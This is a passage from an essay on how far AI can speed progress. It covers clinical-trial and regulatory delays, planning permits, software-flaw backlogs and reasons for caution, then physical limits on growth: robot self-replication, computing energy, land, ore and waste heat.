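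This pattern suggests that AI can design molecules with few safety problems but is not yet better than people at choosing targets that will cure a disease. Even the safety result may overstate what AI contributes. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes the objection that most AI programmes work on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The samples are also small, and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that many results come from the companies themselves.

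The gain would still be worth having if it lasted. With success rates of 50%, 40% and 58% in the three phases of clinical trials, about 12% of drugs pass all three. Raising only the first rate to 80% would raise that share to about 19%, which means 60% more drugs from the same number of candidates.

### What the Covid vaccines compressed

Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within about three days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. The FDA authorised the vaccine 11 months later. A machine that designed vaccines instantly would have cut that time by less than 1%. Moderna's ability to design the vaccine that quickly depended on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA.

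Moderna and the US government saved time in three main ways. They overlapped the stages, starting phase II before phase I had finished and phase III before phase II had. The government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. And Moderna recruited about 30,000 volunteers in under three months, or roughly 10,000 a month, compared with about 20 a month for a typical company's phase III trial in the preceding years.

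Researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch Covid. The final analysis counted 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. If the virus had been half as common, collecting that many cases would have taken roughly twice as long. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety follow-up after the last dose. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have given an answer sooner, but whether to do so was more an ethical decision than a scientific one.

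Most drugs can't be developed this way, because overlapping the stages wastes money whenever a drug fails. If a company builds a $200 million factory for each candidate before the results are in, and one in ten succeeds, it spends $2 billion on factories for every approved drug. If half succeed, it spends $400 million. A better argument for Amodei than the one Teslo criticises is that more reliable drugs let companies afford to do in parallel what they now do in sequence, even if each trial takes just as long.

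### Regulators' own changes

The FDA has been trying to remove some of the delays itself. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, beginning with antibody drugs, and to accept computer models and tests on human cells instead. In December 2025 it proposed dropping many of the six-month toxicity tests on monkeys. These changes mostly save time before human trials begin.

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which summarises documents and reports of side effects. The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that a reviewer had used AI to do in minutes what used to take three days. FDA employees told CNN that Elsa also made up studies. Neither account shows whether the agency now reaches decisions sooner. Even instant decisions would save at most the 1.3 years that the regulatory process takes.

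Starting trials sooner could also save time. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that patients there get their first dose in about half the time it takes in the United States. In August 2026, the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) announced an expedited pilot for early trials. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that the pilot formally launched in September, with drug makers and research institutions as partners. The pilot is too recent to have shown an effect on approved drugs.

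The agency has also proposed a pilot to test AI in early trials. Companies and academics asked it to set specific goals and measures, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Their request is reasonable because without a comparison, nobody will know whether any time saved came from AI or from the simpler rules.

AI might help most with recruitment and the gaps between trials, which companies control themselves. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) describes Tufts University research suggesting that AI tools could take months off finding patients, monitoring trials and interpreting data. But companies don't always want more analysis once a trial is under way, even if an AI could find a better plan. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a deliberately one-sided essay, points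 out that changing a trial's plan can cost $150,000–300,000 and take three to six months, because regulators and ethics boards must approve the change and every hospital must retrain its staff.

### Faster permits and the same objections

AI can speed up a lot of the paperwork in planning offices. The British government tested Extract, a tool built on Google's Gemini that turns old planning maps and documents into digital data. The government reported that Extract takes about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. Another government tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, but the whole process still took far less time than people would have needed to read every response.

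Both tests measured how long a task took, not the wait before construction could start, which can be much longer for a disputed project. A developer proposed Cape Wind, an offshore wind farm in Massachusetts, in 2001 and received federal approval in 2010. Opponents, including wealthy owners of nearby coastal homes, filed more than a dozen lawsuits. The developer won most of them, but it lost its contracts with electricity companies because of the delays and abandoned the project in 2017. Writing the environmental documents in a day would have saved some of those 16 years, but it would not have reduced the opposition to the turbines.

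AI makes objecting cheaper too. In 2025 a British service called Objector began selling AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. Some of these will raise real problems that residents could not have explained themselves. The objections also give planning officers more to read, and if they ignore a valid point, a court may overturn their decision.

Suppose an office can decide 100 cases a month and receives 95. If AI increases submissions by 20%, the office receives 114, and the backlog grows by 14 a month. After a year, 168 cases are waiting, and a new applicant waits about seven weeks before anyone opens the file. AI that let the office decide 20% more cases would prevent this, but a public body may need a year to approve a new tool, whereas applicants can buy one in an afternoon.

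In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after some had used AI to submit large numbers. One of them had sent more than 40 in a single round. The limit protects reviewers' time, but it excludes any good proposals a researcher has beyond the sixth.

### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

In computer security, AI has already moved the limit from finding flaws to fixing them. Finding serious flaws used to take scarce experts, but AI now finds so many that the people who maintain the software can't keep up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.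 About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although some reports were recent and the list may lag behind the repairs.

Well-staffed companies can respond faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But many of the world's most widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. AI can write a fix, but someone still has to check that it doesn't break anything else, release it, and persuade users to install it.

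False reports make this worse. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. Better AI should reduce the share of false reports, but it will also produce more true ones, which each take longer to deal with. Attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, so a growing backlog in software is also a security risk.

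AI can relax this limit further than it can in planning. Only attackers want a flaw to remain, and automatic tests can check many repairs. Maintainers mainly lack time, money and confidence in code they didn't write. Companies that depend on the software could provide the money, and maintainers might eventually trust AI's repairs if its past ones have a good record.

### When delay protects people

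Some delays exist for good reasons. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in other countries, because she thought the safety evidence was inadequate. She had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but evidence of harm emerged during the delay. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States.

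Surrogate endpoints can also mislead experts. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. When researchers ran a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as expected, but they also killed patients. An AI trained on the medical literature of the time would probably have recommended them.

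How long a regulator should wait before approving a drug depends on what it might learn in that time. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe but cause 5,000 deaths if it isn't, and another year of testing would settle the question. Approving it now is better on average only if the chance of harm is below one in six. If AI reliably lowered the estimated chance of harm from 25% to 5%, a delay that would have saved lives on average would instead lose them. Before relying on such estimates, the regulator would have to check them against the results of completed trials.

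Automating a process to speed it up can also remove the person who would have noticed a mistake. From 2015, Australia's government automated the recovery of welfare payments by comparing claims with averaged yearly incomes, and it dropped most of the human checks. The scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people before the government ended it. It used simple arithmetic, and a more capable system might have detected that a yearly average is a poor guide to income in a particular fortnight. But officials and lawyers had raised doubts early on and the government went ahead, so the victims needed someone with the authority to stop the scheme.

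## Physical limits and how fast production can expand

If a government approved every project tomorrow, somebody would still have to pour the concrete. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, build a theory of growth on this point. Making anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions, which are information. They therefore group inputs into hardware and software instead of the usual capital and labour. Hardware means muscles, machines and computers, while software means human thinking as well as computer programs, including AI. Within each group, people and machines can replace each other, but the two groups are complements:

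Output = F(hardware, software)

Before the industrial revolution, hardware was little more than land and muscle, so even unlimited knowledge could not have increased output per person beyond a certain limit. Engines raised that limit by adding a new kind of hardware.

Growiec and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software (σ) at 0.83. They chose this value to fit US growth and wages from 1968 to 2019 and did not estimate it directly. With their weights, a hundred times as much software on the same hardware would multiply output by about 8, and unlimited software would multiply it by about 61. If σ were 0.5, unlimited software would multiply output by only 2.3 with the same weights. In either case, once software is plentiful, output grows only as fast as hardware does. They expect computers to become the scarcest hardware, because AI runs on them.

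### How quickly machines could copy themselves

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that the main limit on physical production has always been the supply of workers, because factories can make more machines but not more people to operate them. AI that could control robots as well as people control their hands would remove this limit, since robots can be manufactured like any other product.

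Binder considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces workers who cost $30 an hour. Running around the clock, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Robots couldn't necessarily double in number that quickly, because they also need machine tools, buildings, steel and electricity, and robots would have to make more of those too.

Let T be the number of years that the robots, together with the factories, mines and power stations behind them, would take to produce a second set of everything. If a share s of their output goes into expansion and replacement, and a share d of the equipment wears out each year, then:

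Growth rate = s/T − d

Doubling time = 0.69/growth rate

Suppose every $30,000 robot works with $270,000 of other equipment, and together they produce $300,000 of new robots and equipment a year. T, the time the system takes to produce its own value in new robots and equipment, is then one year. If 10% wears out annually and all output is reinvested, the system grows continuously at a rate of 0.9 per year and doubles in about nine months. If half of the output goes to consumers instead, doubling takes 21 months. If everything is reinvested but new equipment takes six months to install, doubling takes 13 months. Free robots would reduce T only to 0.9 years and the doubling time to about eight months.

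Binder makes this calculation for the US economy with input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. He adds the equipment each industry uses and finds the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if machines did all the work. The longer version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), allows for construction delays, poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. Output then doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at emergency levels, or in nine months if they never stop. With a plausible amount of consumption, these times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

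These tables assume that inputs are used in fixed proportions, so σ is effectively zero. Growth is still very fast because all inputs, including labour, expand together. A σ below one limits output only while some essential input can't grow.

The economy would take time to reach this pace because it has few robots today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

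*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots replace them, and eventually microscopic machines do the building. Growth accelerates because manufacturers get better at making robots as they make more. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

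### Objections to an industrial explosion

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his estimates. Someone who reposted the interview objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair because he assumes full automation. Binder also measures physical output, not GDP. If robots made goods very cheap, physical output could double while the value of production rose much less, so his result doesn't directly contradict economists who doubt that GDP will grow by 10% a year.

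Another objection is that demand might run out. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand is unlikely to run out early. Beyond that level of output, growth at this pace would need a different motive, such as an arms race.

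Other readers doubted that chipmakers could expand so quickly. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, but he accepted that a chip bottleneck might not show up in his tables because they group chipmaking into a broader industry. An input with a small share of costs can still limit production. The mirrors that Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines are a tiny part of the economy's costs, but the most advanced chips can't be made without them.

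Some tasks may also continue to need people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. But if only a quarter of the workforce could learn them, production could grow only fivefold.

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that making solar panels takes energy, which limits how fast an economy powered by them can grow. Today's panels take roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, so such an economy could not double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else needed energy. Lighter panels would shorten that minimum doubling time, particularly if they only had to last a few years.

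### Robots in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports worldwide counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a worldwide total of nearly 25,000, more than five times the total a year earlier. The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from the head of another Chinese industry body and is reported in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

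Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that more than 60% of the 22,000 were for entertainment, research, teaching and collecting training data. About 2,900, or 13%, were for manufacturing, and 5% were for logistics. Some now work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.

Current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and Unitree sells a child-sized robot for about $13,500. Binder writes that today's AI is not close to doing everything people can do, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

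Robot production could still grow quickly. Chloe Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 humanoid robot shipments from 28,000 to 50,000. If shipments quadrupled every year after that, they would pass ten million a year in about four years, still well below the roughly 90 million vehicles that carmakers build annually from similar parts. But people still do most of the work of making robots, so the recent boom reflects investment and demand and is not evidence that robots can already multiply by themselves.

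### Limits on communication and computing

Robots and factories can ease a shortage of hardware, but they can't overcome physical limits such as the speed of light, which current communication technology is already close to. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, and about 100 in optical fibre, because light travels only two thirds as fast through glass. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person would experience the 200-millisecond round trip through fibre as a 20-second wait. Copies of it on different continents could still work on separate tasks, but they would lose a lot of time if they had to consult each other at every step.

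Computing is much further from its limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes an eight-chip AI server that draws about 12 kilowatts and performs 30 quadrillion simple operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 100 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

However, a single operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the server uses about 140,000 times the minimum energy, so its efficiency could double about 17 times before reaching the limit. Growiec and colleagues cite data showing that the energy needed for a given computation has halved about every 1.5 years over six decades. At that pace, computers would reach the limit in about 26 years.

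Progress will probably slow before then, because chips also lose energy in their wiring and need extra energy to prevent errors. But the limit applies only to erasing information, so engineers could in principle get below it with reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards. Nobody has built a practical one.

The human brain uses only about 20 watts, which suggests that computers can become considerably more efficient. By one central estimate, matching the brain takes a quadrillion operations a second, and a server would need 400 watts to perform them. The operation count is very uncertain, with a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000.

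### Land and ore

Land limits solar power more than it limits energy in general. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). A solar farm in a good location produces roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so supplying that much would take about two million square kilometres, which is the size of Mexico and a little over 1% of the world's land. Ten times as much energy would take 13%, which would compete seriously with farms and forests.

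Most commercial panels turn a little over 20% of sunlight into electricity, and the theoretical limit for panels with a single light-absorbing material is about 33%. Better panels of this kind could therefore save about a third of the land. Panels that combine several materials could save more, and nuclear plants need far less land.

Lower ore quality mainly raises costs. Copper ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, down from about 2% in 1900. When the grade halves, miners must process twice as much rock per tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much further grades would fall if the economy's stock of copper grew with its output.

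| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment needed per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Even tripling the cost of mining would not slow growth much, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. But in rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would have to use something else long before miners turned to such rock. Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

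Oil would run short sooner, because building the equipment for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that running the fully automated economy on solar and nuclear power would lengthen its doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

### Waste heat

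Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can get rid of only by radiating it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give figures for comparing this heat with sunlight. The world uses 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 TW of sunlight and reflects 30% of it, so it absorbs about 121,000 TW. One per cent of that is about 1,200 TW, or 60 times current energy use. The time it would take to get there is:

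Years = ln(60)/ln(1 + annual growth in energy use)

If energy use grows as fast as output, the answer is 180 years at 2.3% growth, 43 at 10% and 16 at 30%. But producers may learn to do more with each unit of energy. The last column of the table assumes that what they can do with each unit grows by 2.54% a year, the rate Hassler and colleagues found for US fossil energy after 1973.

| Growth in output | Years to 1% if energy use keeps pace | Years to 1% with energy saving |
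|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 180 | Never |
| 10% a year | 43 | 58 |
| 30% a year | 16 | 17 |

Energy saving could postpone the problem indefinitely at today's growth rates, as long as the savings continued, but would delay it by only about a year at 30% growth.

Reaching 1% would be serious but not the end of civilisation. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

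Warming = 288 × [(1 + waste heat/absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins. The formula gives about 0.7°C of warming at 1%, without counting changes in clouds or ice that could amplify the warming. The heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre, compared with 0.04 today. Greenhouse gases currently have a warming effect of 2.7 watts per square metre. Another tenfold increase in energy use would bring the warming to about 7°C, and at 30% growth that would take nine more years. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity.

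Nachtrieb and Smith warn that if human energy use grew by 15% a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. They take the 15% rate from the recent growth of data centres but apply it to total energy use. By their figures, AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.05 TW. At 15% growth a year, AI would take about 40 years to reach the 20 TW at which their calculation starts.

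Solar power can add less heat than nuclear or fossil power, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, with perfectly efficient black panels, the added heat is only 30% of the energy produced. Real panels lose this advantage. By the same reasoning, if a black panel converts a fifth of the sunlight and covers ground that used to reflect 30% of it, the panel adds 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

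Reflecting more sunlight is another way to postpone the limit. Raising the share the Earth reflects from 30% to 30.7% would offset waste heat at the 1% level, though large-scale changes in reflectivity could alter rainfall. Companies could also move some energy use off the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith note that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Orbiting computers would radiate their heat directly into space, but this would do little about the heat from factories and homes.

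### Growth in value without more energy

Output can also become more valuable without using more energy. A drug that cures a disease may take no more energy to make than one that only treats the symptoms. Growiec and colleagues know of no limit on the number of useful ideas, so they think software can keep improving after machines reach their physical limits. They add that an essential part of output must remain material, if only to keep machines running and people alive.

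How far value can grow on a fixed supply of energy depends on σ. Suppose energy use stops growing when energy takes 6.8% of spending, the long-run share that Hassler and colleagues estimated, while everything else becomes infinitely productive. Output can then grow by a factor of at most (1/0.068)^(σ/(1−σ)), by the formula used earlier for perfect software.

| σ between energy and everything else | Maximum increase in output |
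|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.06 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times |
| 0.8 | 47,000 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

For energy, economists use a σ of about 0.02 over one year and 0.5 over five. Nobody has measured σ over a century, and the table shows that the answer depends almost entirely on that value.

Using energy more efficiently raises each of these ceilings in proportion. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum, so greater efficiency could at most double their output per unit of energy, while computing has far more room to improve.

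Energy use could also grow a great deal before waste heat limited it. If the world used energy equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it would be using 60 times as much as it does now. That is several times what a tenfold increase in physical output would require, even with no gain in efficiency.
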